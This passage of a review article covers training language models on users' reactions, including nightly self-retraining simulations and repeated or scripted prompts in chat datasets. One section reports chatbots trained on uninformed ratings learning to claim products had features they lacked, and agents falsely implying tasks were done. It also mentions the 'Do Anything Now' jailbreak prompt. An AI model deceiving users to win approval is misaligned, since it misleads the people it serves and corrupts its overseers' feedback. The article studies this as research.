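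The gains were modest. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for the user feedback they contained raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges answers to general requests, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised it to only 50.7%, and the model's score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell slightly. The method also cannot independently tell good feedback from bad. If a user insisted that 1900 was a leap year and the model's answer changed to match, training would make the right answer less likely.

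Users' replies may be more useful when combined with an outside check. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combined simulated users' reactions with a test of whether an agent had completed its task. This improved the average result, but results in some areas got worse. Most of the gain came from telecom support, where the replies were especially informative.

### Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction

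Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed two methods for training models on conversations and called them Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). In both, a model first uses a user's past messages to write a "persona", a summary of up to five points about how that person likes the assistant to respond.

User-Guided Rewrites requires a user reply that contains feedback. The model revises its earlier answer based on that feedback, for example by adding statistics if the user asked for them. The rewrite and the original then form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the better answer.

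User-Based Rewards covers requests that users didn't follow up on. The model writes 64 answers to the same request, and an existing reward model scores them based on the request and the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair. The user hasn't commented on any of these answers, so only the request and the persona carry the user's influence.

Both methods then train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, described in the first section, but add the persona to the model's input. The model can therefore learn to give statistics to a person who wants them without giving them to everybody.

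The conversations came from WildChat. To clean them, Jin and colleagues removed a much-repeated template for image prompts and dropped users with more than 100 conversations, because programs had often written those users' prompts. They also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were training. The users had been reacting to ChatGPT's answers, so some complaints may refer to faults that the new answers didn't have.

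For the main test, the team held back the last five conversations from each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model read a summary of each user's preferences and chose between a trained model's answer and ChatGPT's original. The table shows how often each model won without seeing the persona, and its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Wins against ChatGPT | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
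| None (original Llama) | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| User-Guided Rewrites | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| User-Based Rewards | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on what the users had said. Rewriting answers without looking at the feedback raised the win rate by 13.8 percentage points, and using the feedback added 5.7. Personas added 3.4 points to the reward-based method. On AlpacaEval, which isn't tailored to particular users, feedback and personas made less than one point of difference. Feedback and personas therefore seem to have helped the model suit individual people more than they improved its answers in general.

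Filtering mattered more than the feedback itself. The team discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, and pairs that looked poor for other reasons. User-Guided Rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with this filter and only 2.5 without it. According to Jin and colleagues, the raw data contained poor prompts, harmful feedback, and replies that contradicted the user's own earlier request.

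Ten people also compared answers on 50 conversation turns each, and they preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. This confirms that the training helped. It does not show whether the feedback helped, because the comparison left out the model trained on rewrites made without feedback.

A separate experiment tested the method on maths. Real maths conversations weren't available, so Jin and colleagues took 10,000 faulty solutions and simulated a user who pointed to the first wrong step without explaining how to fix it. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had located the errors beforehand, so the simulated user was far more reliable than a real one. Still, the result suggests that a user who can spot a mistake may help a model even if they don't know the right answer.

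Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from ten. All the training used a fixed set of old conversations, so the results don't show what would happen if the model kept retraining for weeks on reactions to its own latest answers.

### Online Experiential Learning

RLHI still needs a reward model to decide which answers are better. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to do without one in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. Their system turns records of past use into written lessons, then trains the model to act as if those lessons were in its prompt.

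In the extraction stage, the model reads records of its own attempts one at a time. After each record, it adds to its notes something that might help in future. The researchers repeat the process ten times with different random choices to get ten sets of notes.

The consolidation stage uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. Both see the same situation from a second batch of records, but only the teacher gets the notes. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token. The loss is

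$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $e$ is the notes, $|y|$ is the length of the response, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the student gives "left" and "right" 50% each, while the teacher, having read that there is a hole on the right, gives them 80% and 20%. The divergence is about 0.22, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher without the notes. The improved model then goes back into use and produces new records for the next round.

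Cursor's hint-based training of Composer 2.5 works on much the same principle. The consolidation step comes from *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), which also applied it to maths problems.

Dong and colleagues tested Online Experiential Learning on two small text games, but it hasn't been tried on users' conversations. The model wasn't told the rules of either game. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. After each move the game describes what happened, for example that the player hit a wall. The table gives the share of new game maps that the models solved.

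| Game and model | What the model learned from | Supplied as text | Trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 4 billion parameters | Nothing | 7.5% | – |
| | Raw game records | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| | Extracted lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion parameters | Nothing | 7.3% | – |
| | Lessons from a larger model's games | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| | Lessons from its own games | 23.8% | 31.1% |

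Raw records were almost useless for training, but lessons drawn from them helped a lot. A model learned more from its own games than from a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too hard for it to follow. Later rounds improved the results further, and by the third round the Frozen Lake model's responses were about 30% shorter. That model kept most of its ability to follow unrelated instructions, while a comparison model trained on text written by the teacher lost some of that ability.

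This process does not check whether the lessons are true. Some of the Sokoban lessons that Dong and colleagues reproduce are wrong. In them, the player's goal is to walk to the target and the box is an obstacle, but the aim of the game is to push the box to the target. Other advice, such as checking for walls before moving, is sensible and may be why the lessons helped anyway.

A game gives accurate feedback when the player hits a wall, but users can be mistaken or joking, or want something that nobody else wants. A model that learned from their replies could infer a false rule and train it into its weights, with no reward to correct it. The game results show that training without a reward can work when the feedback is reliable, but it is disputed whether feedback in conversations is reliable.

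### The case that users' replies are too noisy

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the prompts that led to approval were slightly more toxic than average in both the WildChat and LMSYS datasets. Some users praise a model for agreeing to an improper request, so a developer who rewards every approved answer would also reward the model for agreeing to such requests.

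Prompt quality varied with user feedback in LMSYS but hardly at all in WildChat. On a 0-to-1 scale covering qualities such as specificity and realism, random LMSYS prompts scored 0.31, those that led to complaints 0.23, and those that led to approval 0.18. Many of the prompts that led to approval were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. In WildChat, all three groups scored between 0.31 and 0.33.

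Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps to produce a better answer. They took 1,000 conversations with complaints from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the original chatbots, generate two new answers for each, one using only the user's request and the other also using the failed answer and the complaint. A reward model compared the two answers.

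The version that used the complaint won only 19% of the time in LMSYS and 9% in WildChat. When the reward model was also given the complaint, these figures rose to 48% and 44%.

Finally, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 new answers of each kind and had GPT-4 score the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer and more detailed requests from real users. These are the scores for training on WildChat, where higher is better:

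| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Of the three training methods, using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

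Some of the noise came from the detector, GPT-4o-mini, rather than the users. On conversations that the team had fully annotated by hand, 61% of the replies it flagged as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback. When it had to separate complaints from approval and neutral messages, only 30% of the replies it labelled as complaints were complaints. Many of the replies labelled as complaints in the training data were therefore probably mislabelled.

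### The case that the evaluators are biased

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback works but that the usual evaluations don't detect its benefit. Like Liu and colleagues, they compared models' answers with and without feedback, but their comparison was cleaner because both versions started from the same faulty answer. Liu and colleagues showed the faulty answer only to the version that used the complaint, which may have put that version at a disadvantage, since a model can do worse by patching a bad answer than by starting afresh.

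In one experiment, researchers had a model add a small fault to good answers to 500 difficult questions, such as swapping a cause with its effect or deleting an essential step. The model also wrote a casual user complaint explaining each fault. Seeing the complaint raised the share of faults that a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the share that a small model (Qwen3-8B) fixed from 49.2% to 80.8%. In a smaller test, even a bare "wrong" helped, by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

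The other experiment used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

A more powerful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. On the real conversations, it chose the large model's revision without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one with feedback 32.5% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also examined the 215 cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. Gemini picked the fixed answer in 34.0% of them and the unfixed one in 62.8%. For the small model's revisions, it picked the fixed answer in 54.0% of such cases.

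One reason seems to be that evaluators miss the same things as the models they evaluate. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions of answers with planted faults, it was right 87.7% of the time on faults it could fix without help, but only 72.2% on those it had needed feedback to fix. Style also played a part, because the judge tended to like changes to tone and formatting, which were more common in revisions made without feedback. Feedback led to more changes of substance.

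The figures for real conversations are much less certain than those for planted faults. In real conversations, a problem counted as fixed if, in effect, the revision did what the user wanted. That favors a model that was given the user's complaint, even when the complaint is mistaken. If a user wrongly insisted that February 1900 had 29 days, changing the answer to 29 could count as a fix. The planted faults avoid this problem because the researchers knew what was wrong.

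A model also decided which problems were fixed, and on real conversations it often disagreed with a human annotator. Their agreement was 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For planted faults it was 0.81. Kappa can be low when nearly all cases get the same verdict, so the 0.24 doesn't mean they disagreed most of the time, but it makes the 89% and 53% hard to rely on as exact figures.

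The sample was also selective. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions that it should be vegan. A model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the classifications checked. The reported gains come from this subset, and all of them are improvements to individual answers, because the researchers didn't train any model on the feedback.

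### What the two studies establish together

Complaints help a model produce what the user wanted, but an evaluator that hasn't seen the complaint is likely to undervalue the result. Liu and colleagues' results support this, since their reward model rated the revised answers much more favourably when the complaint was included in its input. Their low win rates are therefore weak evidence that feedback is useless.

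Neither study shows that training on ordinary complaints makes a model better for everyone. Only Liu and colleagues tried it, with mixed results. A likely explanation for the losses on WildBench is that the training data included many complaints that applied to one person, along with messages that weren't complaints at all. For example, a model trained to answer the original pasta request with a vegan recipe learns to add a requirement that most people don't have. A biased evaluator might also explain some of the losses, but this is less likely because the same evaluator gave the feedback-trained models higher scores on MT-Bench.

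A fairer test would train only on complaints that apply to everyone, then have people or programs check whether the faults were gone. Jin and colleagues instead filtered with a reward model, which is riskier. Filtering this way removes many bad rewrites, but it may also discard good corrections that the reward model can't recognise, including some that the language model could not have made without the user's help.

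## A small model retrained every night on its users' reactions

Most of the experiments described so far stopped after a few rounds of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) ran the cycle for much longer, with nobody correcting it. The study covers 127 simulated deployments, some a year long, in which a small model works by day and trains each night on its own attempts. The idea is that a model on a phone or laptop could improve from its owner's reactions without sending them to a company.

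Kongsilp compared several judges for choosing which of the day's attempts the model should learn from. With the best judge, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 and stayed there, but with others it rose for a week and then fell below where it started.

### The shop and the nightly training

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model gets a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, then searches, clicks through pages and buys something. An attempt ends with a purchase or after 15 steps. WebShop scores each purchase from 0 to 1, depending on how well the product's type, attributes, options and price match the request. Kongsilp used a reduced version with 1,000 products.

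The model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. Its original weights $W$ never changed. Training adjusted only an adapter, a small set of extra weights of a kind called LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the model's large ones:

$$W' = W + sBA.$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale. A 1,000-by-1,000 $W$ contains a million numbers, but with Kongsilp's settings $B$ and $A$ together would contain only 16,000. A night's training took one to four minutes on a single graphics processor.

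Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. At night the model learned to imitate the attempts that the judge had accepted, along with recent examples from earlier nights. Usually every morning, it took an exam of 50 tasks that it never trained on. The exam score is the average reward times 100.

The runs differed in their training method as well as their judges. In runs judged by anything other than the true outcome, the model could retry a rejected attempt with a hint. If the judge accepted the second attempt, it became an example, and the two attempts formed a preference pair for direct preference optimisation. The runs judged by the true outcome had no retries or preference pairs, which may explain part of the gap between them and the others.

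### What the model learned from the true outcome

In the first experiment, the simulated user reacted plainly. It stayed silent 20% of the time and otherwise used a fixed sentence for each outcome. These are the average exam scores after two weeks, with five runs per judge (one self-judging run crashed):

| Judge | What it used | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own reward, accepting 0.5 or more | 63.2 |
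| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the user chose, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | The same, plus the user's reply | 23.1 |
| No training | – | 14.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the model learning to press "Buy Now" and finish the purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks, and those purchases earned 67 points on average, for an overall score of about 13. After two weeks of training on the true outcome, it bought something 99% of the time and averaged 63 points per purchase, for an overall score of about 62. Its choice of products was no better than before. In the runs that "collapsed", the model almost stopped buying.

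A habit like this is easy to teach. In the runs judged by the user's stated verdict, the model learned from at most seven examples in two weeks, all correct, and three of the five runs still reached 54 to 61. The habit may also be unusually easy to destroy, so a subtler skill, such as picking better products, might improve and decline more slowly.

### Decline under self-judgment

The model did well at first when it judged its own work. By day 7, the runs without the user's words averaged 55, not far below the runs that used the true outcome. By day 14, every self-judging run scored lower than it had on day 7.

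Kongsilp then followed five new runs for a year, letting the model see the user's words when it judged itself. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, were back at 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. The one run that used the true outcome for a year finished at 61. Changing the adapter didn't help much either. Kongsilp tried four designs, including two that froze older adapters to protect their contents, but all four fell from 46–53 on day 7 to 26–38 on day 14.

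The likely cause is that the model accepted too many of its own failed attempts, which made up 17–47% of the training examples in the self-judging runs. However, the self-judging runs with more failures did not clearly end worse than those with fewer, and the retries and preference pairs may also have contributed. Training on self-generated text can degrade a model in other ways, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the runs that used the true outcome also trained on the model's own attempts.

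Experiments in maths provide better controlled evidence. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 models answer each problem several times and rewarded each model for answers that matched its own most common one. The models improved, then deteriorated rapidly. When the researchers removed the problems on which the most common answer was wrong, training stayed stable. Before the decline, the most common answer had been correct less and less often, so the models were training on their own errors and then making more of them.

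He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the mechanism with a formula. If $p$ is the probability of the model's most common answer, training towards that answer can at most raise it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version. Suppose a model says that February 1900 had 29 days in 60% of its answers, and $\beta$ is 1. If each round reaches this maximum, the share rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. The formula doesn't contain the correct answer at all. If the model had started with 28 in 60% of its answers, it would have become just as sure of that. Actual training moves only part of the way each round, but in the same direction.

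In their main tests, on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, He and colleagues tried five such self-derived rewards under many settings. Nearly all eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps. Training sets of 128 problems or fewer did not cause a collapse within 600 steps, perhaps because they changed the model less. Larger sets did, and a personal assistant's training data is probably more like those, since the assistant meets new tasks every day.

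Self-judgment can work when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In an arithmetic puzzle that required reaching a target number, He and colleagues found that a model kept improving while checking its own solutions. Larger models may also judge themselves better than the one Kongsilp used. Where checking is hard, a limited number of outside answers can help. Wang and colleagues obtained the correct answers to a selected 20% of problems, which consistently worked better than relying on majority answers alone.

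### When users are polite about failure

Kongsilp next had a separate model judge the shopping model from users' reactions. The judge was given the request, the user's words and what the user did next, such as leaving or repeating the request, but never what the shopping model had bought. The judge's weights stayed fixed, so the shopping model couldn't change the standard it was judged by.

The reader could rate a reaction as exactly right, acceptable, in need of a change, wrong or unclear. An attempt rated "exactly right" or "acceptable" became a training example, but "acceptable" ones counted half as much. Unclear reactions were not used for training.

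The first version of the reader trained mostly on WildChat replies that Peng and colleagues had labelled for their reward model. It worked fairly well with the plain-spoken user. Four of five runs were at 34–59 on day 14, and none had the steep decline seen under self-judgment, although they used at most seven examples each, compared with about 250 in runs that used the true outcome.

Kongsilp then made the user more realistic. It had one of six personalities, a set of probabilities determined how it reacted to each outcome, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote its replies. If the model bought nothing, the user gave up half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise stayed silent. Many of the users who gave up did so politely.

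A second version of the reader, trained on labels from a larger model, misclassified this politeness as approval. In one case, the user wanted the loafers mentioned above, and the small model bought nothing. The user replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and left. The reader rated the attempt exactly right with 92% confidence, so the small model trained on it.

Three of the five runs fell to scores of 0–3 after the first night and never recovered. Each had learned from one to three failures of this kind that night. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14.

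A few bad examples could do so much damage because there were few good ones to outweigh them. Training could also give failures extra weight, because Kongsilp counted each step of an attempt as a separate example. An attempt without a purchase often ran to the 15-step limit, while a successful one took about three steps, so one failure could count as much as five successes. Once the model bought less often, more users gave up politely, and the reader approved more failures. In the collapsed runs, failed attempts made up 96–100% of what the model learned from.

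Kongsilp tried counting each attempt only once and waiting for five new examples before training. Two of five runs still collapsed, which suggests the main problem was what the reader accepted.

The reader's average error rate had looked acceptable. On test reactions from other kinds of conversation, it had approved only 2.9% of those that the larger model considered negative. But on recorded reactions from the shop, it mistook 15.8% of polite complaints and give-ups for success. An average over all kinds of reaction is a poor guide when the errors are concentrated among failed attempts, which the reader most needs to keep out of training.

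### How polite are real users?

Kongsilp chose the probabilities for the simulated user, so they don't show how often real people thank an assistant that has failed. Simulated users may be too polite. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that language models playing users were more polite than real users, who were often confrontational when a service failed.

Real users also often try to fix a problem before giving up. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, in about half. In 78.7% of those, users took active steps such as correcting the model or rewording the request. A developer would get clearer evidence from these users than from a shopper who says thanks and leaves.

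Even so, thanks are an ambiguous signal. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that people typically thank a chatbot in their last message, so thanks may partly be a way of saying goodbye, much like the farewells Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions.

Dissatisfaction is also hard to detect in what people write next. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that disappointed them. On a measure where guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%, GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the user's next message, and the best method scored about 33%. The dataset is small, but its labels came from the users, while most studies of this kind rely on someone else's guess about how users felt.

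### A stricter reader, and too few examples

Kongsilp's third reader first checked whether a reaction gave a clear verdict on the result. It did not count thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging, reluctant acceptance or silence as clear verdicts. It then classified only the clear verdicts as good or bad.

On 2,622 recorded reactions, this reader misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. It also correctly identified fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. The test was not fully independent, because Kongsilp wrote the new labelling guide after seeing the earlier failure and included an example almost identical to the loafers reply.

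In five new runs with the same realistic user, four scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the 63 the model reached with the true outcome. The fifth fell to zero after the reader let through a single polite give-up on the first night.

Kongsilp extended these runs to 60 days, and the scores of the four good ones gradually fell from 36–44 on day 30 to 9–22 on day 60. By then they were no better than the runs in which the model judged itself, while the runs that used the true outcome still averaged about 62. Only 2–10% of the examples in the four declining runs were failures, but the reader had accepted so few attempts that the model learned from only about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 in the runs that used the true outcome. It used just 10–13% of its own good attempts.

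It isn't clear why scarcity would make a model worse instead of just slowing its learning. One possible cause is how Kongsilp mixed old and new examples. The store held 40–50 attempts, so at two a day an example stayed in training for about three weeks, compared with roughly two days at the higher rate. The model may have overfitted to a handful of old attempts, many of them made by earlier versions of itself. The preference pairs could also be responsible. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two examples a day, which would help show whether scarcity alone causes the fade.

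### A correlation of −0.81

Across the 97 two-week shopping runs that learned from at least one example, those with a larger share of failures among their examples tended to score lower on the final exam. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that scores always fell as the share of failures rose. It weakens to −0.61 without the runs that used the true outcome, all of which had no failures and high scores.

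The correlation is weaker evidence that accepted failures cause harm than it appears to be. Once a model stops buying, all its new attempts fail, so a higher share of failures is a result of collapse as well as a cause.

The first night is a better test because all the runs started at about the same level. Kongsilp used one of the three readers as judge in 20 runs. In seven of these, the model learned from a failure on the first night, and six of the seven ended at 0–3. Of the other 13, one ended at 6 after the model never learned from anything, and the other 12 ended at 28 or higher. The sample is small, and the readers and users differed between experiments, but the contrast is hard to explain by chance.

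### Customers who couldn't see the outcome

The simulated shopper always knew what the model had bought. In the last experiment, Kongsilp used $\tau^2$-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes flight bookings and shop orders by calling software tools. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, following instructions that Kongsilp had not written.

The customer sees the conversation but not the company's database, which determines whether the agent succeeded. An agent can therefore charge the wrong card, confirm that everything is done and receive sincere thanks. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), to pass an earlier version of the test, the agent had to leave the database in the one correct state and give the customer all the requested information.

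Kongsilp ran the stricter reader on this test for 30 days, with two sizes of model and three runs each. Only 20% of the conversations it accepted had succeeded. In the other 80%, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the job, but the customer mistakenly called the result perfect. The reader correctly identified the customer as satisfied and accepted the conversation with 99% confidence.

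The table shows the share of exam tasks completed before training and after 30 days. The models never practised telecom.

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |
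| 0.6 billion parameters, reader | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |

The clearest harm was that the larger model lost almost all its ability to do airline tasks when it learned from customers' reactions. Kongsilp thinks the smaller model avoided this because it learned from so few conversations, but that explains little, since it learned from 2.4 a day and the larger model from 2.6. With three runs per condition and at most 40 exam tasks per subject, changes of less than about 10 points could be noise.

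Learning from the true outcome also lowered the overall score. About three quarters of the successful examples came from airline tasks, where these small models succeeded more often. The larger model improved on those tasks but got worse on the others. Training only on successes gives a model the most practice at what it can already do. A developer could try balancing the examples across subjects, but Kongsilp didn't test this.

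Real customers might be more suspicious or ask for a confirmation email. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customer with human users in the earlier version of the test and kept the agent and the scoring the same. A similar experiment with nightly training would show whether people thank a failing agent as often as Gemini did.

### Waiting until the user knows

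Training on the reactions of people who can't see the result can also teach a model to mislead them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that, with such feedback, training favours whatever looks best to the evaluator. If this differs from what is best, the model must be making its results look better than they are, doing the task less well to make a good impression, or both. The first problem appeared in the study by Williams and colleagues, where the simulated travellers couldn't see that their bookings had failed.

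*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy in which the evaluator learns the outcome of the advice before rating it. The researchers trained one shopping chatbot on a simulated customer's immediate ratings and another on ratings the simulated customer gave after learning more about the purchase. In a study, 200 people had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

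| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first of the two chatbots had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. People initially liked the two almost equally, so an A/B test of immediate satisfaction would not have detected the difference.

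Liang and colleagues could reveal the outcome immediately because they had invented the products. In ordinary use, a developer has to wait for it. Kongsilp proposes learning from what people do, such as returning an item, cancelling a booking or editing the result, because a missing purchase can reveal a failure that a polite customer doesn't mention. These signals would also be more plentiful than clear verbal feedback, but they can arrive weeks late, and a customer who never notices the wrong payment method won't produce one.

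## Automated prompts and ratings in chat data

Kongsilp's shoppers and customers were language models by design. In a real chatbot's logs, it is much harder to tell whether a person or a program wrote a prompt. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both come from free websites that didn't ask people to register. People could ask questions on these sites, but they could also use a script to submit large batches of text, such as 15,000 recipes to translate. A large part of both collections appears to be automated input.

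### What the repeated prompts ask for

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured repetition in WildChat-4.8M, the largest version of WildChat, which has about 3.2 million public conversations. They counted a conversation as templated if its first 500 characters were shared by at least 100 conversations. They found 774 of these templates, and the conversations that used them made up 39% of the collection. The ten most common templates accounted for over 15%.

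The most common template, with about 201,000 conversations, is an instruction to play an AI called Zexy in a group chat for the gaming app Blockman Go. The next, with 146,000, is a request for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Others in the top ten are requests for Russian texts about films, recipes in French, or a judgement on whether a text is a job advert. One template with 44,000 conversations is a request for "synthetic data" showing several styles of thinking, so somebody was probably using the free chatbot to write training text for another model.

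All the templates except the Midjourney one, nine of the ten, arrived in bursts after September 2024, when the daily number of conversations rose sharply. Hicke and Tomlinson left that period out of their main analysis. Removing the templates shrinks the bursts by more than half, but an unusually large number of conversations and apparent users remains, so the definition probably misses a lot of automation.

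Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who built the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset, sorted prompts from 100,000 of its English conversations into 20 topics. Two of the topics contained many prompts with the same template, and the researchers thought scripts might have submitted these in batches.

*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* tried to remove scripted conversations. It dropped conversations whose opening message appeared word for word more than three times. One such message, "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt", appeared almost 1,000 times. It also dropped conversations whose opening messages had the same first or last 25 characters. These filters cut the number of English conversations by 62%, from 777,000 to 295,000.

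### Why the true share is unknown

Both studies counted repetition, which is only a rough guide to automation. Two programmers who begin with "Write a Python function that" share their first 25 characters. Another filter, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), removes any conversation whose first message contains a seven-word sequence found more than 100 times in the collection. This can also remove messages that people typed themselves, because many people use common seven-word phrases such as "I want you to act as a".

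People also copy prompts from one another. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that many users had pasted the same prompts from the internet to get around ChatGPT's safety rules. One of these, known as "Do Anything Now", was sent 2,337 times by 531 users. People may have copied the Midjourney template too, since it requires an idea to work on, which a person can supply as easily as a program.

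Schools are another source of repetition. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that many visitors to compar:IA, a French government website for comparing two anonymous chatbots, asked identical short questions, such as what the capital of France is. Others repeated longer exercises word for word. Some of this is probably homework, since the site is popular with schools and universities, but the site also suggests prompts.

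Filters based on repetition also miss some automation. The 500-character rule can't detect a script that puts the changing material first and the instructions last, or one that writes the current date at the top. It also ignores templates with fewer than 100 uses. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) instead looks for speaker labels in the first message, which suggest that someone has pasted in a whole conversation history. The same filter removes every conversation that mentions certain video game characters, because one user had written so many of them. That user may well have been a person, but one person who writes that much can skew a log almost as much as a script can.

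Counting by sender avoids some of these problems. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) grouped English WildChat conversations by internet address and flagged an address if the same long passage kept turning up in its messages. This rule would not flag 500 people who each paste the same prompt once, but it could flag someone who pastes their CV into every message. The paper removed 5,777 addresses, about 6% of the total, and kept 92,557. The removed addresses could account for a much larger share of the conversations, since one script can send thousands.

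The choice of filtering rule changes the result a lot, even on similar data. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) removed near-duplicates from 478,498 English WildChat conversations and kept 384,336, a cut of 20%. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) started with 284,168 non-toxic English WildChat conversations, discarded those with repeated ten-word sequences in the first message, and kept 135,901, a cut of 52%. The 39% for WildChat-4.8M is therefore best read as the share of conversations with a much-repeated opening. The share sent by scripts could be higher or lower.

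Commercial chatbots probably have fewer scripts among their consumer conversations than WildChat, because WildChat gave away model access that script operators normally have to pay for, but this is hard to check. Hicke and Tomlinson also studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, from which likely bot content had already been removed, but they don't report how much there was. Companies are much better placed than outsiders to publish this figure, because they can use logins and payment records to recognise automated traffic.

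WildChat would be unrepresentative even without the scripts. Before the bursts, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations among its least active users and programming 14.5%, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% for Copilot.

### How one template changes what training optimises

Suppose a single template supplies a share $s$ of the training conversations. Training lowers the average loss over all of them, which is

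$$L(\theta) = s\,L_T(\theta) + (1-s)\,L_R(\theta),$$

where $L_T$ is the average loss on the template's conversations and $L_R$ is the average on the rest. Imagine that training could produce either of two models. The specialist has a loss of 0.1 on the template and 0.4 on everything else, while the all-rounder has 0.3 on both.

| Template's share (invented example) | Specialist's average loss | All-rounder's average loss |
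|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 6% | 0.382 | 0.300 |
| 20% | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| 40% | 0.280 | 0.300 |

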